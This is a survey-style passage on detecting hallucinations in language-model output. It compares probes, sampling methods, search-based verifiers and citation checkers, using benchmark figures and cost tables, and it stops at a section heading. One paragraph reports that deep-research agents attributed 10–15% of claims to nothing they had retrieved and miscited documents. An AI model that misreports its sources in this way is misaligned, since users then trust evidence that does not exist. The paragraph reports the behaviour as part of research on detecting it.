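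In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label each item by searching the web for it. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when they also trained small add-ons to the model, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. The probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation, so it could stop an answer partway through.

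This check uses evidence only during training, and errors in that evidence carry over to the check. When the researchers planted false details in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The AUROC therefore measures agreement with a search-based labeller that makes a fair number of mistakes.

A probe normally needs access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for closed models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this by probing an open model as it reads text that another model wrote. The probe detected statements that the supplied source didn't support, with an average AUROC of 0.859 across the tasks in RAGTruth. It transferred well to HaluEval's questions, where length alone is enough to predict the label, and less well to dialogue and summaries.

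The main weakness of probes is that they often transfer poorly to data unlike what they were trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on different kinds of true and false statements. Each scored above 0.95 on its own kind, but one scored about 0.28 on others, so it mostly ranked false statements above true ones. Training on all the kinds together fixed this. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's test of invented details, a simple probe fell from 0.78 on familiar tasks to 0.62 on new ones. Their own detector, an add-on that reworks the model's internal activity before classifying it, still scored 0.93 on a Qwen model but fell to 0.65 on a Llama one.

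It is also unclear whether probes can catch a firmly learned misconception, because the model may process it much as it processes a fact. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that reading static internal states fails on such errors, as sampling does.

### OpenHalDet: sixteen detectors on the same answers

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own method on their own choice of questions. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four main models, two Llama and two Qwen. The 17 datasets include trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and tool calls. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers.

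Results depended heavily on the task and the model. SAPLMA, a probe, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B but 0.67 on its news summaries. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence reached 0.59 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.73 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

More access to the model raised the best achievable score but did not guarantee an improvement. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that use only text averaged 0.661, those that also use word probabilities averaged 0.665, and those that use internal activity averaged 0.659. The last group included both MIND, at 0.755, and CCS, at 0.567, so an operator with full access could do worse than one who only compares the wording of several answers.

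Li and colleagues timed the detectors on one GPU with Llama-3.2-3B, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Gathering the evidence, mostly by generating extra answers, often took nearly all the running time.

| Detector | What it needs besides the answer | Seconds per 100 examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Word probabilities | 4.5 | 0.773 |
| PRISM (a probe) | Internal activity and training labels | 4.8 | 0.682 |
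| Stated confidence | One short extra reply | 10.9 | 0.577 |
| Self-evaluation, as in P(True) | One longer extra reply | 173.9 | 0.748 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Five extra answers | 435.3 | 0.815 |
| Semantic entropy | Five extra answers | 443.8 | 0.644 |
| SelfCheckGPT, comparing embeddings | Five extra answers | 444.0 | 0.792 |

Perplexity takes about a hundredth as long to compute as SelfCheckGPT and comes within 0.02 of its AUROC. SAR, which weights sampled answers by how similar they are to one another, has the highest score in the timing comparison, 0.848. Its listed time of 5.1 seconds probably excludes generating the five extra answers it needs.

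The AUROC figures in this table are rough because each dataset contributed so few examples. The probes' figures are affected most, since probes also have to be trained on those examples. SAPLMA scored 0.583 here, compared with 0.760 on question answering in the full test of the same model. Li and colleagues also used the test answers to decide whether high or low values of each score count as suspicious. This is probably why none of their AUROCs falls below 0.5, and it makes the weakest detectors look better than they are.

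Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.625 against 0.760 for perplexity. *The Illusion of Progress* had found the two almost equal on the same model, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as consistently better than word-level confidence in the original experiments. Differences in the questions, the number of samples and the way of grouping them could all contribute to these discrepancies, so the published ranking of these methods is a poor guide to how they will rank on a new application.

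### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

Asking another company's model seems like a way around the stable misconception. Suppose it answers the same question, and the program flags any disagreement. A false answer then passes only if the second model makes the same mistake:

miss rate = P(second model wrong, given first wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

Suppose the second model gets 20% of questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If the two models' errors were independent, the miss rate (the share of the first model's errors that the second model repeats) would be 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7%. If the second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the miss rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

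*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing a checker with a more accurate one may therefore also make its errors more like those of the model it checks.

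More recent measurements also show that different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote doesn't identify which one. In Ding's small comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer to ten of them.

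Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. With that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%.

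This test concerns support, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But 90.9% is much better than the panel's overall 72.0%, so unanimity is somewhat informative. Disagreement is more informative, because when two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong.

Choosing among several models' answers cannot help with questions that every model gets wrong. If these make up a fraction β of all questions, no selection method can be right more than 1 − β of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured β for 67 models and found it close to zero on GPQA with multiple-choice options, but above zero when the models wrote their own answers to the same questions. With four options and 67 models, at least one model will often guess the right answer by luck. Multiple-choice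 tests may therefore make groups of models look more useful than they would be for checking ordinary text.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A model that checks its own work might also be lenient with it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and favoured other models from its family by about as much. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference.

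Researchers disagree about how much of models' apparent preference for their own outputs is real favouritism. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models rate sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list. The preference disappeared when the sets were unlabelled, but judges gave higher scores to sets labelled with their own name, even when the label was false.

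In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge may prefer its own wrong answer simply because it can't answer the question. When they compared each judge's votes for itself with its votes for other models in the same situation, only 51% of the examples from earlier work remained statistically significant.

A judge that passes its own false answer because it makes the same mistake when judging harms a factuality check as much as a judge biased toward its own answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and that the inflation was greatest for models from the same company. Removing names and labels takes little effort and may reduce bias, but it doesn't remove shared mistakes.

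### A proof about detectors that see only true statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any algorithm could detect hallucinations reliably, even with unlimited computing power. Their proof rests on these premises:

- A "world" is a set of true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, but doesn't know which one is real.
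- It receives true statements from the real world one at a time. Each true statement eventually appears, and no false one ever does.
- It can look up whether a statement is true in any of the possible worlds, and whether the language model would produce it.
- After each example, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

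They prove that a detector can succeed for every world on the list only if an algorithm could work out from the true examples which world is real. Earlier work in learning theory showed that very few lists allow this.

To see the difficulty, imagine an infinite supply of statements, all of which the model would produce. In one possible world they are all true, and in each of the others only finitely many are. If the examples start repeating after the thousandth, the detector must eventually conclude that those thousand are the only truths and that the model hallucinates. A new true statement may then appear, followed by more repeats, and so on forever. In that case every statement is true, yet the detector keeps returning to the wrong conclusion. (The paper's own example, which uses the multiples of each whole number, is mistaken, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so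 far eventually identifies the right set. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

The result reverses if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. It can then flag the model once it receives a false statement that the model would produce. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable list of worlds.

The impossibility result is much narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns whether a detector can judge everything a model could ever produce, rather than one particular answer. The detector must also eventually stop making mistakes, so the result doesn't rule out one that is right 95% of the time. The mathematical model leaves out prompts, though the researchers expect the result to extend to them. Many practical detectors fall outside the premises because they receive extra information. Obeso and colleagues' probes learned from labelled errors,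 and a verifier that searches the web receives evidence about the claim it is checking.

The possibility result is just as far from practice, because it assumes that every label is correct and that every false statement eventually appears. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it could still work if some labels were wrong, as they would be with a labeller that misses a fifth of planted errors.

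## Verification against evidence found by search

A search-based verifier looks for documents about a claim and compares the claim with what it finds. This can catch an error that every model repeats, provided that an accurate document exists and the search returns it. For example, if a model has learned the wrong opening date for a town's library, asking it again or asking a similar model may only produce the same date, but a search may find the correct one. The verdict shows only whether the retrieved documents support the claim, although operators usually read it as showing whether the claim is true. The documents may be wrong, or the search may have missed the right ones.

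### The steps of a search-based check

*VERISCORE* (2024) takes an example from a generated biography of Lanny Flaherty: "His notable film credits include The Game." A typical verifier would handle it as follows:

1. **Extract claims.** A language model splits the biography into single statements and drops opinions, advice and anything else that evidence couldn't confirm.
2. **Make each claim understandable on its own.** "His" becomes "Lanny Flaherty's", because neither the search engine nor the judge may see the rest of the biography.
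3. **Write a query.** The simplest query is the claim itself. "Lanny Flaherty filmography" may work better, since it doesn't favour pages that mention *The Game*.
4. **Retrieve evidence.** The search engine returns perhaps ten short extracts, or the program downloads whole pages and selects passages from them.
5. **Judge the claim.** A model compares the claim with the passages, as it would with a supplied text, and answers "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough evidence".
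6. **Stop or search again.** Some verifiers write a new query if the evidence doesn't settle the claim.

Checking some claims requires finding several facts in a fixed order. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". The program has to find out who founded Acme before it can look up that person's birthplace, and it may need another passage to establish that the birthplace is in France.

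Many systems have only two verdicts and count missing evidence as "unsupported". An "unsupported" verdict may therefore mean either that the evidence contradicts the claim or that the search found nothing useful.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored an answer by the share of its claims that a chosen source supports:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

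Human annotators used Wikipedia to check biographies of 183 people written by three commercial systems of the time. They found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The average biography contained 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and checking a biography cost about $4.

To reduce that cost, Min and colleagues had a model judge each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT estimated InstructGPT's score at 82.1% without the passages, almost double the true figure, and at 47.6% with them.

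The paper reports an error of less than two percentage points, but only with the best automated method chosen for each system. One method's score was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. The error is also measured on the overall score, where false passes and false flags can cancel out. As a verifier, ChatGPT judged single claims better than that method did, but often gave a less accurate overall score because most of its mistakes were false passes. A small error in the overall score is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust a flag on one claim.

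SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia and covers subjects other than biography. FActScore's extraction step left "His" unresolved in the Flaherty example. SAFE uses one model call to resolve such references and another to decide whether each claim is relevant to the question. *VERISCORE* estimates that the fixed instructions for these two calls alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an objection that the relevance call discards many claims that evidence could have settled.

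SAFE may then search five times for one claim, with a model call to write each query and a final call for the verdict. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 + 5 × 2 + 1 = 13 calls in total.

### Fewer calls and fewer searches

VeriScore extracts only checkable claims and searches once for each. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, calculate that an average answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims still needs 60 calls: 14 to extract the claims, 23 to search and 23 to judge. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and puts all the results into one prompt. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters then extracts and judges every claim in a single pass. The average time fell from 104 to 23 seconds, which is 4.5 times as fast, although the paper states 6.6 times. The two systems' scores had a correlation of 0.80, which shows that VeriFastScore imitates VeriScore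 fairly well but doesn't show that either is accurate.

Searching separately for each claim also repeats work. Zheng and colleagues found that between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that earlier systems retrieved for an answer were duplicates. They trained EAVer, a small model that groups related claims, searches only for the groups it is unsure about, and keeps notes that it can reuse for later claims. The table shows their results on FaStFact-Bench, a human-labeled benchmark that EAVer was not trained on. The search counts are averages over this benchmark and another.

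| Verifier | Searches per answer | Miss rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 61.5% | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

*FIRE* (2024) also searches only when the model is unsure, and reports search costs 16.5 times lower than those of earlier systems. In this test, it ran about a third as many searches as SAFE.

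Surprisingly, the first four systems in the table, which all ran on GPT-4.1, had a lower macro F1 than GPT-4.1 without search. Three of them caught more unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did alone, so they presumably raised more false alarms too. The comparison is rough, though, because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims worded similarly to a human annotator's, and the search systems often split answers so finely that many of their claims were not scored.

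The labels in the other test set, which VeriScore produced, may be unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues reran VeriScore, it missed 55% of the claims labelled unsupported. Changes in the underlying model, Google's results and the wording of the claims could all have contributed.

In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) also found that SAFE splits text very finely, extracting 94 claims from an average answer of 465 words, compared with 34 for VeriScore. ElementCheck checks whole sentences and breaks up only the complicated ones. With GPT-4o-mini, average balanced accuracy was 53.5% for SAFE, 64.5% for VeriScore and 64.8% for ElementCheck. ElementCheck reached 70.4% with the larger Qwen3-235B, so changing the model made more difference than switching between VeriScore and ElementCheck.

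Short search extracts are least likely to be enough for checking technical claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for long research reports that reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about each one. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on the paper's own test. Similar verifiers had influenced the test's labels, because an auditor changed a label whenever a verifier's argument against it was convincing. This may have widened the gap.

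Agents that search and then write up their findings can misreport them. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six research agents on 100 tasks chosen because such agents tend to fail on them. Depending on the agent, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in what the agent had retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong document. A verifier's written explanation therefore also needs checking against its sources.

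### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A wrong verdict can come from a failed search or from a model that misreads good evidence. To separate these causes, Pavlíček and colleagues checked 293 claims twice with the same 9-billion-parameter model. In one condition, the program searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had selected. In the other, it searched the full sources, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. With one search per claim, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower on the full sources. Planning several searches, or letting an agent choose its own, didn't recover the lost accuracy.

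Even in the easy condition, the system made mistakes that better searching couldn't have prevented. It found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, and for 33 of them the judge had received all the evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of the 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but the program's consistency rules overturned it.

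One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. Given a passage contradicting the claim, the judge wrote that the claim was refuted but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no passage marked as supporting the claim, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". This was still wrong, but it kept a false claim from being accepted as true. On real-world claims, the same rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

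Giving the judge more text can make it miss more unsupported sentences. One experiment tested ElementCheck without its second search and without the step that decides which sentences to break up. This reduced system detected 16% of unsupported sentences with ten search extracts per sentence, 11% with twenty extracts, and 9% with passages from full web pages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the additional text contained more irrelevant material.

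A second search for only the unresolved parts of a sentence worked much better, raising the detection rate from 16% to 52%, though the false positive rate also doubled from 5.5% to 11%. The second pass also gave the judge a narrower claim to assess, which may explain part of the gain. Pavlíček and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from further searches, possibly because their judge always assessed the original claim.

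### UniFact: the same answers with and without evidence

Researchers have mostly tested search-based verifiers and evidence-free detectors on different data. Su and colleagues built UniFact to run both on the same answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered questions from six test sets, some of which require combining facts. A judge model labelled each answer true or false using the reference answer and its supporting text, so "hallucination" here means a false answer. Four students reviewed 1,602 labels and agreed with 97% of the "false" ones and 99% of the "true" ones.

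Thirteen detectors used word probabilities, agreement between samples or the model's internal activity. Four verifiers searched Wikipedia by keyword and had no access to the reference material. Su and colleagues also tried five combinations of the two approaches. The table shows the best AUROC in each group.

| Test set | Llama, no evidence | Llama, search | Llama, combined | Qwen, no evidence | Qwen, search | Qwen, combined |
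|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, linked facts | 0.699 | 0.649 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.590 | 0.724 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparisons | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.818 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.729 |
| HotpotQA, comparisons | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.799 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.823 |
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.822 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.803 |
| PopQA | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA | 0.767 | 0.736 | 0.825 | 0.745 | 0.812 | 0.860 |

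The best evidence-free detector beat the best verifier in seven of the twelve comparisons and lost in five. This comparison favors the detectors, because the best was picked from thirteen detectors but only four verifiers. An operator also has to choose a detector in advance, without knowing which will score best. MIND, a probe, was the best detector for Llama's answers to PopQA, at 0.804, but scored only 0.556 on Qwen's answers to the same questions.

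The best combination came first in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the results for a single fixed combination are weaker. One such combination averages two suspicion scores, one from a language model that judges retrieved passages and the other from the entropy of the answering model's word probabilities. The average beat both scores in six comparisons, tied with the better score in one, and did worse than the better score in five. It tended to do worse when one of the two scores performed close to chance.

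Another combination uses the verifier's verdict when the evidence settles the question, and the entropy score when the verifier answers "not enough information". It beat both components in nine comparisons. On Llama's answers to PopQA, it scored 0.809, compared with 0.487 for the verifier alone and 0.585 for the entropy score alone. Part of that gain probably came from allowing the verifier to abstain, since the verifier alone had to choose between true and false.

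Su and colleagues also measured how often one method was right about an answer that another had misjudged. The average was about 50% for two methods from the same family and 63% for a detector paired with a verifier. If the correct method were always chosen when the two disagreed, a detector and a verifier together would be 14.4 points more accurate than the better of the two alone, compared with 11.8 points for two detectors and 10.2 for two verifiers.

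Detectors and verifiers fail for different reasons. Detectors often flagged true answers that the model could have worded in many ways. In one case, the model correctly answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, then added some history of the band. Verifiers failed when the search did not find the right evidence. Asked "Who plays Cindy Lou Who on the Grinch?", a model correctly named Taylor Momsen. The verifier searched with the question alone, found no passage about Momsen, and labelled the answer a hallucination. When the query also included the answer, the search returned a passage that names Momsen in the role, and the verifier accepted the answer.

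A failed search can also let a false answer pass. A model credited the theme from *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton, and the verifier accepted this without any relevant evidence. When a better search found a passage crediting Barry De Vorzon, the verifier flagged the answer. The verifier should have returned "not enough evidence" after both failed searches.

Adding the answer to the search query improved AUROC in nine of twelve comparisons when a language model was the judge, but in only six of twelve when the judge was a smaller trained classifier. The risk is that a query containing a false answer may return pages that repeat it.

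### What a check costs

The cost of checking one answer is roughly:

cost = claims × searches per claim × price per search + input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) priced each search at 2.5 cents and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The next table applies these prices to the searches and tokens that Wang and colleagues counted for an average 465-word answer. Wang and colleagues ran the systems on GPT-4o-mini, so the totals are only illustrative.

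| System | Searches | Search cost | Token cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, one search per claim | 94.0 | $2.35 | $0.45 | $2.80 |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | $0.84 | $0.14 | $0.98 |
| ElementCheck | 21.3 | $0.53 | $0.12 | $0.65 |

If SAFE used all five of its searches for every claim, searching alone would cost $11.75. The price per search matters just as much as the number of searches. If each search cost a tenth as much, VeriScore's total would fall to about 22 cents, most of it for tokens.

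VeriScore costs about 2.9 cents per claim in total. If 2% of claims are unsupported and the verifier catches half of them, as VeriScore did on FaStFact-Bench, it checks 100 claims for each unsupported one it catches, at a cost of $2.91. If 30% of claims are unsupported, each catch costs about 19 cents.

In *VEX-Bench*, language models wrote deliberately misleading articles, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them with web searches. The researchers measured the cost of writing directly but estimated the cost of checking from the number of searches and the length of the agent's transcripts. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average, and checking one cost an estimated 17.9 cents, including 11.5 cents for searches. The two cheapest models wrote articles for just over 0.1 cent each, and checking each of those cost more than 20 cents.

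The agent spent 11.5 cents per article, which pays for between four and five searches at 2.5 cents each. That is far less than a system that searches for every claim would spend. Ordinary answers may need even fewer searches, since they aren't written to mislead.

### What search cannot settle

A search may return ten pages that all repeat one mistaken article, and together they provide no more evidence than that article alone. The verifiers described here judge the passages they receive without tracing where each page got its information. The model may also have learned the error from that article, in which case the search results will support its wrong answer.

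Sources can also contradict themselves. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page on the film *Kick* whose table listed one award, while its text mentioned several and cited a news article that didn't support this. A verifier that retrieved only the text would have accepted the false claim that the film won several awards.

For disputed questions, the verdict can depend on which passages the search returns. Rajendhran and colleagues saw labels flip when Google returned passages on both sides. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a public competition on real-world claims in which no system scored above 0.1 on the classes for conflicting or insufficient evidence. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a scientific source may support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

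Experts also find such claims difficult to judge. In the *DeepFact* study, PhD-level specialists judged claims from research reports in their own fields and were right about only 60.8% of the hidden test claims. Four fifths of those test claims contained planted errors, so rejecting every one would have scored about 80%. The experts' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence and arguments from verifiers. For a disputed claim, showing a person the evidence on each side may be more useful than giving a single verdict.

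Recent events cause a different problem because the relevant pages may not exist yet or the search engine may not have indexed them. The day after a company replaces its chief executive, most pages still name the previous one, so a verifier could flag a true statement. Early news reports often copy one another and may need correction later. A verifier can reduce these errors by comparing the date of each page with the date the claim refers to, and by answering "not enough evidence" if every page is older. It should also record when it searched, since a correct verdict can go out of date.

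Some facts aren't online. The agent in *VEX-Bench* could search only public information, so it couldn't settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data. As in a record lookup, whether a missing mention counts against a claim depends on what the source should contain. Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia's page for the 1934 film *Cleopatra* doesn't mention Julia Faye, and that Faye's page doesn't mention the film. This is fairly good evidence that she wasn't in it, because such pages usually list the main roles. They also marked as unsupported a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, because his page doesn't mention it. But that claim may well be true, since many people give to charity without anyone writing about it.

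## Citation checking: rules, models and lookups on the same task

Checking whether a cited paper exists is easier than checking whether an actor gave to charity, because bibliographic databases are meant to list every published paper. A reference also has a fixed form, with a title, authors, a year, a venue (the journal or conference) and often a DOI. Researchers have compared rules, models and database lookups on the same references.

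Hallucinated citations drew attention in January 2026, after the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted for 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report at least 100 confirmed cases. Fortune (2026) reports at least 53 affected papers, while The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports 51. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

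Another large AI conference, ICLR, screened its 2026 submissions with a program that extracted each submission's references and looked them up in several databases and on the web (ICLR, 2026). The program had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references whose non-English titles a submission's authors had translated into English. Area chairs reviewed the flags first and the program chairs then checked them all by hand, so at least three people looked at each flagged submission. The conference rejected submissions with confirmed hallucinated references and let their authors appeal.

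Other audits had the same difficulty. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined references in computing education research and found that most of the suspicious ones were ordinary irregularities or valid variants. Only 30, in 14 papers, contained invented information. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched for references whose titles matched nothing in its databases. At one stage 2.33% had no match. Better title extraction alone reduced this to 1.54%, before a further search of Google Scholar. The unmatched rate was stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. Few authors were using language models before the rise, so the earlier rate is a useful estimate of the program's own errors.

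### How HALLMARK tests citation checkers

An audit can confirm that flagged references are false, but it can't easily count the false ones it missed. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger built *HALLMARK* to measure both kinds of error. It contains 2,526 references in BibTeX, a format that stores each detail in a labelled field. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, nearly all from five machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 contain one of 14 types of error, and the researchers obtained them in four ways:

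- A program altered real references, for example by replacing the authors with those of another paper.
- GPT-5.1 invented references. The researchers discarded about 12% of these because they closely matched real papers.
- The researchers designed some entries to evade particular kinds of check.
- They collected 108 false references from published papers and other documented incidents.

*HALLMARK* sorts citation errors into 14 types and counts all of them as hallucinations, even when the cited paper exists. Some are easy to find, such as a publication year in the future, while others are subtle, such as the title "Attention Is All You Want" instead of "Attention Is All You Need".

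An audit of the two public test sets found that the researchers had wrongly labelled 52 real papers as hallucinated. When three language models later judged these papers, their majority verdict was right for only about a third, so a panel of models would have repeated most of the labelling errors.

The next table gives results for the main public set, which has 513 genuine and 606 false references. Unless noted in the table, the models had no access to databases.

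| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier (DOI) lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.1 with database access | 0.967 | 0.478 |
| bibtex-updater (rules and database lookups) | 0.820 | 0.051 |
| bibtex-updater followed by Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 |

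The last two rows are upper bounds because the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and the benchmark's categories partly mirror the tool's checks. They also accepted a genuine reference only if its title appeared in at least two databases, which makes the genuine half unusually easy for a lookup tool to confirm.

The model rows show results from particular dates. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's false positive rate on this set rose from 0.072 to 0.154 and its detection rate from 0.752 to 0.906, although the model name, prompt and settings stayed the same. The results also depend on the prompt's wording. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 0.580 to 0.212. The order of the models hardly changed with the prompt, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual figures.

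More than half of the references in this set are false, which is far from normal. Suppose instead that 2% of 10,000 references are false:

| Checker | False references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 183 of 200 | 1,578 of 9,800 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 of 200 | 6,880 of 9,800 | 2.6% |
| bibtex-updater followed by Sonnet 4.6 | 198 of 200 | 363 of 9,800 | 35% |

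Sonnet and DeepSeek catch almost the same number of false references, but DeepSeek flags more than four times as many genuine ones.

Even 2% is probably an overestimate for accepted papers. If the 4,841 NeurIPS papers had 50 references each, the 100 confirmed cases would be about 0.04% of all references. At that rate, only about one in 90 flags from the best row would be right. GPTZero's tool surely missed some cases, and the rate may be higher in submissions than in accepted papers. GPTZero had earlier scanned 300 ICLR submissions and published one confirmed case from each of 50, although those 300 may not have been typical.

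### Why database access can add false alarms

Giving GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per reference raised its detection rate from 0.837 to 0.967, but its false positive rate also rose, from 0.411 to 0.478. In the May run, Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose much more, from 0.127 without tools to 0.431 when it could call bibtex-updater.

The researchers trace this to how the models treat a missing record. CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv each cover only part of the literature, so a real paper is often missing from at least one of them. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the model and applied three fixed rules to the same searches of the three databases:

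| Flag the reference if its title is missing from | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any database | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| Most of the databases | 0.417 | 0.201 |
| All three databases | 0.251 | 0.049 |

Flagging a reference only when all three searches fail removes most of the false alarms but misses three quarters of the false references. Many of these have a real paper's title but some other detail changed, so the title search succeeds. A good rule also needs to compare the other details. The bibtex-updater tool searches several databases, picks the closest record, and checks the DOI, title, authors, year and venue against it. If it finds neither a matching record nor a clear contradiction, it can leave the reference undecided.

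A search can also fail because the database didn't respond, and a checker that treats this as a missing paper will flag real references as fabricated. In one comparison, 53.7% of references had at least one lookup that never finished. With access keys and a slower request rate, this fell to 10.0%, and the run was faster because the program spent less time retrying.

Database access works better where the records are good. *HALLMARK* includes a separate set of 341 journal article references that ChatGPT produced for literature reviews in 42 subjects. Walters and Wilder checked them by hand in 2023. On this set, GPT-5.1 had a false positive rate of 0.285 alone and 0.045 when it could call bibtex-updater. The genuine articles are well indexed, so the model rarely had to interpret a missing or partial match.

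Authors in poorly indexed fields and venues face more false alarms. The false positive rate, averaged over 18 checkers, was 0.44 for papers from the ICML conference and 0.09 for those from CVPR. None of the genuine ICML references in the public sets has a DOI, while all the CVPR ones do.

### Papers newer than the model

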